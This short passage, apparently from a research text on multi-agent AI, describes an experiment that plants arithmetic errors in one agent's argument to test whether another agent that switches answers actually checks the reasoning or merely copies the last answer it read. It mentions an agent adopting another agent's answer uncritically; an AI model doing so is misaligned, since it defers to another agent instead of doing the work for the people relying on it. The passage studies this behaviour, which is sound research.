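The same approach works for an agent that changes its answer after reading another agent's message. It may have checked the argument or just adopted the last answer it read. An experimenter can plant an arithmetic error in the argument and generate the agent's reply many times. The agent should change its answer less often than it did with the original message if it checks arguments, and just as often if it copies answers. If the two rates are the same, the experimenter should also try an obvious error, because an agent may check arguments and still miss a subtle one.
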